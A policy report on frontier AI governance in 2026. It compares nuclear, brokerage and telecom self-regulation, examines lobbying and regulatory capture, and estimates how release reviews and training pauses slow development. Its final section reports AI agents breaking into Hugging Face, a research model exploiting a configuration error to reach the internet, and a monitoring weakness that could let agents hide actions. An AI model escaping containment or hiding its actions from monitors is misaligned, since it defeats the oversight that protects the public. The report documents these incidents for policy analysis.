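The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a plant or take away its licence. It relies heavily on embarrassment among the utilities' chief executives, who learn at private meetings how their plants compare. A poor score worries the other executives too, because another accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives a largely favourable account of this system.

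Reactor owners also have money at stake in each other's safety. Under federal law, if an accident at one reactor exceeds its owner's basic insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, up to about $158 million per reactor. Utilities also jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and takes INPO's assessments into account. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

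The government sees more of INPO's work than the public does. NRC staff can read its plant evaluations, but INPO insists that they stay confidential so that employees will speak frankly. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily, partly because INPO might stop sharing them if they became public. The NRC also relies on INPO to oversee much of the training of plant staff. INPO wrote part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the United States submitted for international review in 2026.

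In at least one case, peer pressure failed until the public regulator stepped in. INPO's private inspectors repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC found that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left.

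In 2002 both layers of oversight missed a danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving a lining about one centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection but let the owner postpone it. Its inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision.

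The industry's overall record is much better than it was in 1979. A typical plant had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Over the same period, average output rose from less than 60% of the maximum to about 90%. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that credited INPO with reducing shutdowns and increasing time at full power.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because no group of American utilities stayed outside it to serve as a comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and many plants later passed to companies that specialised in running them. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and these changes in ownership raised plant performance by about 10%. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities'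 own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If the true risk were one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 5%. With today's 94 or so reactors, that risk would mean a meltdown about every 16 years. Shutdown figures are more informative because shutdowns are much more frequent than meltdowns.

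INPO now has to persuade new companies to take part. Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine firms in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans fewer inspections, which Nieh justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, but the Peach Bottom case suggests that this culture depends partly on the regulator. Participants in a February roundtable at the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could speak up for a strong regulator.

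AI developers share some of the utilities' fear that one company's accident will hurt them all. But they do not have to pay for one another's accidents, and they compete directly. For much of INPO's history, most utilities had their own territories, so they could show a visiting engineer their methods without losing customers to that engineer's employer. Utilities also lose money when safety is poor. Place says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a safety test may make money by launching sooner.

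### FINRA and the stockbrokers

FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, has more formal power than INPO. Congress authorised self-regulating associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. It writes rules, sets qualifying exams, inspects firms and punishes violations. Brokers fund it through fees, but they cannot move to a more lenient competitor because membership is compulsory.

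FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. In 2020 it imposed about $57 million in fines, barred 246 people from the industry and expelled two firms. The following year it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and other failures, and ordered it to pay about $13 million to customers. The rarity of expulsions does not show whether FINRA is lenient, because some bad firms close or leave before it can expel them.

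The government can see much of FINRA's work because the SEC inspects the organization and reviews its rules and penalties. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories and many customer complaints, so outsiders can check how well the system works.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. FINRA's data helped customers and employers identify risky advisers, but some firms hired them anyway.

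FINRA's most serious known failures involved large frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through an American brokerage that FINRA supervised. A committee of FINRA's board later found that staff received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 but did not pursue them far enough, partly because staff doubted that FINRA had authority over the certificates.

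The SEC did no better. Its examiners had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, but the agency did not sue him until 2009. It also received several detailed complaints about Bernard Madoff's fraud but never verified whether he had made the trades he reported. A public supervisor with full legal authority over a private one can therefore miss the same fraud.

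FINRA has records that AI auditors lack, including brokers' trades and complaints from customers who lose money. An auditor of a frontier model has no comparable stream of complaints about, for example, the model's ability to help build a biological weapon. Expulsion is also less disruptive among brokers, because customers can move to thousands of other firms. Excluding one leading AI developer could remove a product that hospitals and government departments use every day.

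### AT&T as a permitted monopoly

The government allowed AT&T to keep its dominant position within limits. By 1913 AT&T had bought many competitors, and the Justice Department was suing it under antitrust law. On 19 December that year, Nathan Kingsbury, one of its vice-presidents, sent the attorney general a letter promising that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competing companies without approval. The government accepted, and the letter became known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

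Like the White House Accord, it was a corporate promise rather than a statute, although the threat of an antitrust case gave AT&T a strong reason to keep it. Officials soon loosened the limits, letting AT&T buy telephone systems if it sold a similar number of lines elsewhere. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them, and the commission then approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests. By 1934 the company controlled about four-fifths of American telephones.

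State commissions set local telephone rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate service. Regulators could see AT&T's accounts but had trouble judging the large cost of equipment. The local companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's own manufacturer, whose prices no regulator set directly. Customers paid for the system through their telephone bills, which an inflated equipment price could raise.

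AT&T provided a reliable national network, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. But AT&T used its position to block even trivial products. In the 1940s it objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a court overturned the decision the following year.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and break it into three competing manufacturers. By then Western Electric was making missile systems and running Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Department argued that a break-up would disrupt this work. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson made this argument in a letter to the attorney general, and a House subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied the draft.

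The parties settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and government work. It also had to license all its existing patents, nearly all for free, and future ones at reasonable rates.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared other companies' later citations of the 7,820 patents covered by the AT&T decree with citations of similar patents that it did not affect. Citations of the AT&T patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, which suggests that more inventors were building on them. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

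The benefit appeared only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, a newcomer could use AT&T's patents but still had trouble selling equipment, because AT&T owned most of the telephone companies and bought mainly from itself. The study therefore supports opening up a dominant company's technology only where the company cannot shut newcomers out of the market.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed a break-up on national security grounds, but this time the Justice Department persisted. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect in 1984. The security argument had helped preserve the company's structure for nearly three decades after 1956.

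AI developers compete more than AT&T did, but security agencies could come to depend on one of them much as they depended on AT&T. The American military kept using Anthropic's models in a war after the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company. AT&T's patents are a less useful precedent for AI models, because forcing a company to publish its model weights would also give them to criminals and foreign armies.

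### When delegation worked

The nuclear case is the closest to a success, and it had all four conditions in the table below. The owners shared the cost of accidents, they could count small failures, and they knew the NRC could shut a plant. Those conditions were all present at once, so nobody can say how well INPO would have done with only one or two of them.

Governments could withdraw permission most easily when someone else could do the work. The FAA could take the final checks back from Boeing because the FAA's own inspectors could issue the certificates. The government had no replacement for AT&T, so officials who wanted to punish the company also had to consider whether doing so would disrupt telephone service.

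| Condition | Evidence from the four industries | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | Reactor owners must help pay for one another's accidents. Other aircraft makers did not have to pay for Boeing's crashes. | An accident could hurt every developer's reputation, but the others would not have to pay for it. |
| Frequent, measurable failures | Nuclear plants count shutdowns, and FINRA records complaints. MCAS gave the FAA no such warning before the first crash. | Several developers have disclosed incidents, but no federal law requires them to report every serious one. |
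| A capable public regulator | The NRC acted when peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom. The FAA did not understand MCAS well enough. | CAISI and the NSA can test models, but few officials have the necessary skills. |
| Credible withdrawal of permission | The FAA took certification work back from Boeing, and the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The government could not easily replace AT&T. | The Commerce Department restricted two models in June, but the Pentagon could not immediately do without Claude. |

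## Regulatory capture and political pressure on companies

House investigators blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. Critics make the same charge about AI policy, where companies help write the rules and supply much of the evidence. Officials can also pressure companies by using their power to grant or withhold permission to reward friends or punish critics.

### How an industry gains influence

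In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A small group whose members each have a lot to gain organises more easily than a large group whose members each lose a little. Suppose a weak safety rule saves six AI developers $50 million a year each and costs 130 million households $300 million in fraud and other harm. Each developer can afford a team of lobbyists to defend the rule, but each household loses only about $2.30, which is too little to justify the time it takes to read about it.

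Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed closely with railways and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

AI fits the theory only partly, because AI companies disagree about regulation and fund opposing sides in elections. Voters also care far more about AI than they did about truck weights. In a November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

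A company can also gain influence over a regulator that relies on it for information. Without lying, the company can report the five tests its model passed and leave out a sixth that its engineers are still arguing about. A regulator that cannot run the tests itself may never learn about the sixth test.

Officials may also be lenient with a company they hope to join, and companies can hire people who know how a rule was made. Wei and colleagues report that large AI developers hired former congressional staff who had worked on important AI policies, and used them as lobbyists.

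Companies can also influence policy through shared assumptions, friendships and status, which Wei and colleagues call cultural capture. An apparent consensus among companies influences governments too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "governments are often very deferential to industry".

### What the evidence on AI can prove

All of these are ways to influence policy. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, they amount to capture only if there is a defined public interest, policy has shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and deliberate industry action helped cause the shift.

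Neither of the two main studies of AI policy covers all three. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. In 15 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, in which companies steer the discussion towards some problems and away from others. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

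These numbers reflect the beliefs of a small group of well-placed observers, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies had no chance to give their side.

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought AI companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds. Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before AI companies' executives and investors set up the political committees that spent heavily in 2026.

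*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do. A search for these in 100 news articles found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

How often lobbying appeared depended heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 from a collection that experts had shared with one another because it dealt with regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles but only 2 of the 75. Companies may have lobbied more often than the Reuters figure suggests, since private meetings rarely make the news.

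Judging what counted as a mechanism was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44 and agreed on none for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any instances they could not agree on.

Several of the 27 mechanisms would fail Carpenter and Moss's test even if everyone agreed on the labels. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may harm the public without influencing any regulator. The paper describes itself as mainly descriptive and does not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any rule. Its call to treat capture as an emergency goes further than its evidence supports.

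### Lobbying by AI companies

Official disclosures provide firmer figures, at least for spending, which American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter. The table combines third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) with first-half figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia's first-half figure is its nine-month total minus its third-quarter figure.

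| Company | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.89 million | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) puts the three companies' third-quarter lobbying spending at about $7.5 million, not $5.8 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates that this was 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference between the totals to accounting, because Nvidia reports under tax rules and the other two companies report under the lobbying law.

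Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* reports that dozens of AI-focused defence start-ups spent more than $10 million in total over nine months.

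The disclosures list subjects but not what a company asked for. OpenAI, for instance, discussed protection from antitrust law for competitors that share information. Developers might need that protection to warn one another about a dangerous fault, but it could also help them agree to compete less. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a declared expense does not show that any public decision changed.

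### Spending on the 2026 elections

The AI industry put much more money into the midterm elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The largest network opposed to strict regulation, Leading the Future, began in August 2025.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows that the committee took in $25.2 million in the first three months of 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, attributed equally in the filing to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The rest was bank interest. From its launch to the end of March, the committee received $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Greg Brockman,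 OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each.

News reports often give a higher figure. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, for example, says Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, while the filings imply about $50 million. The higher figure may include pledges, or money for related groups that do not report to the commission.

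The committee's first-quarter filing shows $10 million in transfers to other political committees and no direct spending on campaigns for or against candidates. The network has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that AI committees sent opposite messages to different voters. An advertisement in Utah praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while one in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

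The network backs candidates who want one national framework for AI instead of separate state rules. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

Public First, a rival network, supports stricter regulation. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. This condition limits Anthropic's role less than it seems to, because the group can use that money for its other work and spend more of its remaining donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately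 gave the network $1 million.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him. NDTV Profit gives slightly higher figures, with $15 million from Public First supporting him and $8 million from Leading the Future opposing him. Bores lost, although his side spent nearly twice as much as the other.

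After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 won seats in Congress, but many ran in safe districts and would probably have won anyway. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

Disclosure can also come too late for voters. The affiliate Building the Future began running advertisements in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. On 1 December, Transformer's tracker still listed no donors for the affiliate, because the tracker's donation data stopped at the end of September.

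Leading the Future's campaign against state rules meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since its donors have an obvious interest and have acted on it. But Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December, so policy had not moved in the direction the donors wanted. An investigator would also have to show that a single national rule would be worse for the public than the state laws, which depends on how strict the national rule is.

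### Compliance costs and smaller developers

A large company can also gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $20 million a year on audits, security and paperwork. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million, enough to drive the smaller company out of business.

A size threshold removes this barrier for small developers. The Illinois audit requirement, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller ones pay nothing. For a developer just above that threshold, the same $20 million is about 4% of revenue, still about 130 times the leader's share. A developer just below it would also have a reason to stop growing.

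Lawmakers could make that jump more gradual by adding duties in stages, perhaps a published safety plan at $500 million and a yearly audit at $1 billion. They would also need a test based on spending, as in the FRONTIER Act, to cover a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. A laboratory that can afford a $1 billion training run can probably find another $20 million. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed dismissed concerns about barriers to entry for this reason, though the argument is weaker for a company that builds on someone else's model.

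Smaller laboratories cannot make even this rough calculation for the federal review framework, because the White House has not published it. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it in August. Those companies could start preparing before the others. Developers of open models also fear losing customers to developers of closed models, though being excluded from the framework could help them catch up with the leaders.

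These complaints describe a plausible harm, but nobody has published evidence of lost customers. The White House chose to keep the framework secret, and there is no public evidence that the large companies asked it to. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of capture, even if the secrecy helps those companies.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and SB 813

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 813, the California law under which the state will designate expert bodies to audit AI developers that volunteer for it. Their support can look suspicious because companies seldom ask for more oversight. To test whether this was capture, an investigator might define the public interest as competent, independent checks whose results reach the public and which preserve injured people's right to sue.

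Someone who suspects capture can point out that the law requires almost nothing of the two companies and lets findings about their models stay private. Both companies already used outside testers, so they need to change little to comply. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. The companies can also cite SB 813 when a legislator proposes compulsory audits.

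The innocent explanation fits the facts at least as well. A developer that takes safety seriously might want auditors the public trusts, and state approval would help. SB 813 is voluntary for rivals too, so it does not keep them out of the market. The bill also lost the provision most useful to developers, a legal presumption that could have protected them in lawsuits.

The bill's history does not show a clear shift towards industry. Legislators dropped the commission that would have set minimum standards, which probably suited developers, but they also dropped the legal protection. Compared with having no law, the public loses little and may gain better auditors. On the public record, SB 813 does not meet the second part of the test, regardless of what the companies hoped for.

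The third part is also open. Letters, draft amendments and meeting records could show whether either company asked legislators to remove the minimum standards. A company's public support for the bill shows only that it preferred the bill to what it expected to happen otherwise. It might think the bill is good for everyone, or it might fear something stricter.

The answer could change by January 2028, when California must publish its criteria for designating auditors. The case for capture would be much stronger if the companies persuaded the state to accept auditors who get most of their income from them, and the audits then missed serious faults. It would also be stronger if lawmakers abandoned a compulsory scheme because the companies assured them that the voluntary one was enough.

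### Pressure from officials

An official with wide discretion and unpublished criteria can do a company great harm without formally refusing it anything. Suppose two developers submit equally capable models, and officials finish reviewing one after 5 days and the other after 30. If the new model would have added 10% to revenue of $65 billion a year, the extra 25 days cost the second developer about $445 million, almost 80 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in nine months. A company in this position may stop criticising the White House, or hire people with friends there, without being asked.

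Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that this has happened.

In the known cases, officials have not simply rewarded friendly companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million over the election cycle, primarily to Republican campaigns. Officials still asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. This is one case, and nobody outside the process knows whether a less friendly company would have waited longer.

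In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a California judge found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but an appeals court disagreed about the motive when it ruled on a related measure.

Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers. Conner finds it easy to imagine the administration doing this in secret as a condition of release, given its order against "woke AI". That July 2025 order covers models that federal agencies buy, and a buyer can reasonably specify what it wants. A condition on release, however, would affect everyone who used the model. Before the review ended, for example, an official might ask a developer to soften a chatbot's answers about the president's record.

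The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. But courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech. A developer would also need to prove that officials demanded the suppression, which is hard if they did so by telephone. No one has reported such a demand under the federal framework.

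Proving favouritism takes much the same steps as proving capture. An investigator must know the standard, show that officials departed from it, and find evidence of their motive. While the standard is secret, the investigator cannot complete the first step. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, who cannot show that they treated a company and its rival the same way.

Pressure can also come from Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Senator Ed Markey has said technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A legislator could use an investigation to punish a company that had funded an opponent's campaign. But hearings and subpoenas usually become public, which gives voters and journalists a better chance of judging the motive.

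### Remedies for capture and political pressure

Published criteria would make both kinds of abuse easier to detect. The government could announce which abilities it tests for, what result would make it object, who decides and how long the decision may take. It could still keep the test questions secret. If it also gave a short reason for each decision, outsiders could see whether a company friendly to the government had passed with a result that delayed a company critical of it. Developers would still train their models to meet the criteria, so the government would need to change the tests regularly.

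Judicial review works better when a regulator punishes a company unfairly than when it is too lenient. A company that officials treat unfairly has an obvious injury and the money to sue, and a judge can examine classified evidence in private. Anthropic got a temporary order within weeks, although the full ruling took more than five months. When a regulator is too lenient, the harm is a slightly higher risk for everyone, and American courts seldom let a person sue over that. Congress could let state attorneys general challenge an approval, and could give the same right to the public advocates that Wei and colleagues suggest.

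Limits on job moves are harder to design. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year after they leave. They can still take a job with an AI company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. A ban on taking the job would prevent this, but it might also discourage engineers from joining the government, which has too few of them. A narrower rule could bar officials from decisions about a former employer or a company they are discussing a job with. Wei and colleagues also recommend better pay and working conditions, so that fewer officials want to leave.

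Such limits do not protect officials from their political superiors. A government tester who finds that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a model made by a critic of the government is safe, needs protection from dismissal and the right to publish at least a summary of the findings.

With that protection, public testing capacity may be the most useful remedy. Government testers with their own computers and staff would not have to rely on the results a company chose to share. They could also contradict a minister who exaggerated a danger. CAISI does some of this work, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary imposed the export controls on Anthropic. A second group of testers, at universities for example, would make it harder for either the department or a company to suppress a result. Wei and colleagues propose giving academics access to computing power and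 data, and funding from outside industry.

Pooled funding could pay for some of this. A levy of 0.1% on AI revenue above $500 million would take $64.5 million a year from a developer with revenue of $65 billion, and nothing from one with $50 million. No single developer could then cut off an auditor or university that published an unwelcome result, but the officials who distributed the money could. An independent federal board might not prevent that, since the president can now remove the members of many such bodies. Multi-year grants under a formula set by law would give testers more security.

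## How far these arrangements slow development

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Neither measure stopped either company from training its next model.

A rule can slow the public release of a model, its use inside the company that built it, or the training of the next one. Most products, such as medicines, do little good or harm until they are released. But a frontier model can write its developer's software, run experiments and help design its successor before its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes nearly the same three stages, with an internal safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

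| Arrangement in 2026 | Public release | Use inside the company | Training of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with officials, then an open-ended period with trusted partners | Probably no limit, though the framework is unpublished | No limit |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days for Fable 5 | Foreign staff barred | No limit |
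| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days from preview to general release | No limit | No limit |
| The Accord | No waiting period | Monitoring, with no level at which work must stop | Monitoring, with no level at which work must stop |
| OpenAI's pauses | Some releases later than planned | Partly stopped | Partly stopped for two weeks in summer, then for 11 days |
| Anthropic's November measures | Some newer models held back | 14 days before a new model may help build a stronger one | At least six weeks' delay |

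Only the companies' own measures delayed training, but the export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, so a longer order of this kind might slow research more than a release review would, even if nobody intended that.

A release review could also slow training by costing the developer money. At the rate worked out earlier, a 30-day delay would cost a developer with $65 billion in revenue about $534 million, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share listing. The delay might also help research a little, since the developer can run experiments on chips that are not yet serving customers.

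Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios investigation, reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research. Employees said these models were harder to control in internal tests and that some might never be released. A mathematician has used a research version of Claude in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities say they have formally verified. Withholding such a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model escaping during research.

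### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days, which is close to several recent estimates. A delay of *d* days then leaves the public behind by a factor of:

2^(d/122)

The 13 days between the preview and the general release of GPT-5.6 correspond to an 8% increase in the length of task a model can handle, and the 18 days without Fable 5 correspond to an 11% increase. A 30-day review corresponds to 19%. If the public's best model can handle a task that takes a person six hours, a model 30 days ahead can handle one that takes a little over seven.

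Anthropic's own caution delayed public access to Mythos by four months, which is a full doubling period and longer than the delay from either government measure. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog.

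If every model is delayed by 30 days, the public stays one month behind, but its models improve as fast as before. The effect is much larger if the developer needs the delayed model to build the next one, because each generation then takes five months instead of four. In the table, both cases start from a capability of 1.

| Time elapsed | Public's best model with no delay | With a month's wait before each release | With a month's wait before work on each next model |
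|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Two years | 64 | 54 | 28 |
| Three years | 512 | 431 | 147 |

The last column overstates how much a waiting rule would slow development, because engineers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the newest model lets them work 20% faster. In 90 days with the old model, they would do as much as in 75 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay their work by 15 days. A 14-day wait would delay it by a little over two days. If the new model doubled their speed, the 90-day wait would delay their work by 45 days, so a rule like this would slow development more as AI did more of the research.

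Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei has proposed that kind of rule, with a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version. According to Tech Trenches, the voluntary wait exempts alignment, security and safety research, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. A team that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could plausibly describe its work as either safety or capability research.

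### Longer delays in medicine and nuclear power

Compulsory approval has caused much longer waits in other industries. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared American approval times for the first high-risk medical device of each kind with those for later ones. The first devices spent 34% longer in review, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimated that this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

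The newness of the technology explained little of the extra wait for pioneer devices. Approval times fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, so much of the delay apparently came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted. This counts against an unpublished review framework for frontier models, because almost every one is a pioneer. An extra 7.2 months for each model would leave the public behind by a factor of about 3.5.

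Stern's comparison measures the cost of delay but not the injuries that closer review may have prevented, so it cannot show whether the waiting was worth it. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of its kind, which fits the worry that delay favours companies with more money.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent for a training licence, because American utilities needed a permit before they could build a reactor. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, found that the time to build a plant grew from about 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, and estimated that this roughly doubled the final cost. He blamed regulators for repeatedly changing the requirements, sometimes after construction had begun, so that workers had to redo finished work.

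Cohen had no comparison group of similar plants built under stable rules. Interest rates also rose in the 1970s, and electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which gave some of them reason to build slowly. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined five decades of cost data. It attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour, and found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Licensing was therefore probably one of several causes. A licensing authority for AI could avoid the most wasteful kind of delay by fixing the conditions before training begins and changing them midway only in response to a serious danger.

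### How the companies' pauses ended

No American authority made an AI developer stop training in 2026, but OpenAI twice stopped some of its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it prevented frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes both steps.

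OpenAI's pause was partial. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and launched GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed both activities on 1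 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart. Outsiders knew something about its defences, because METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed them in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

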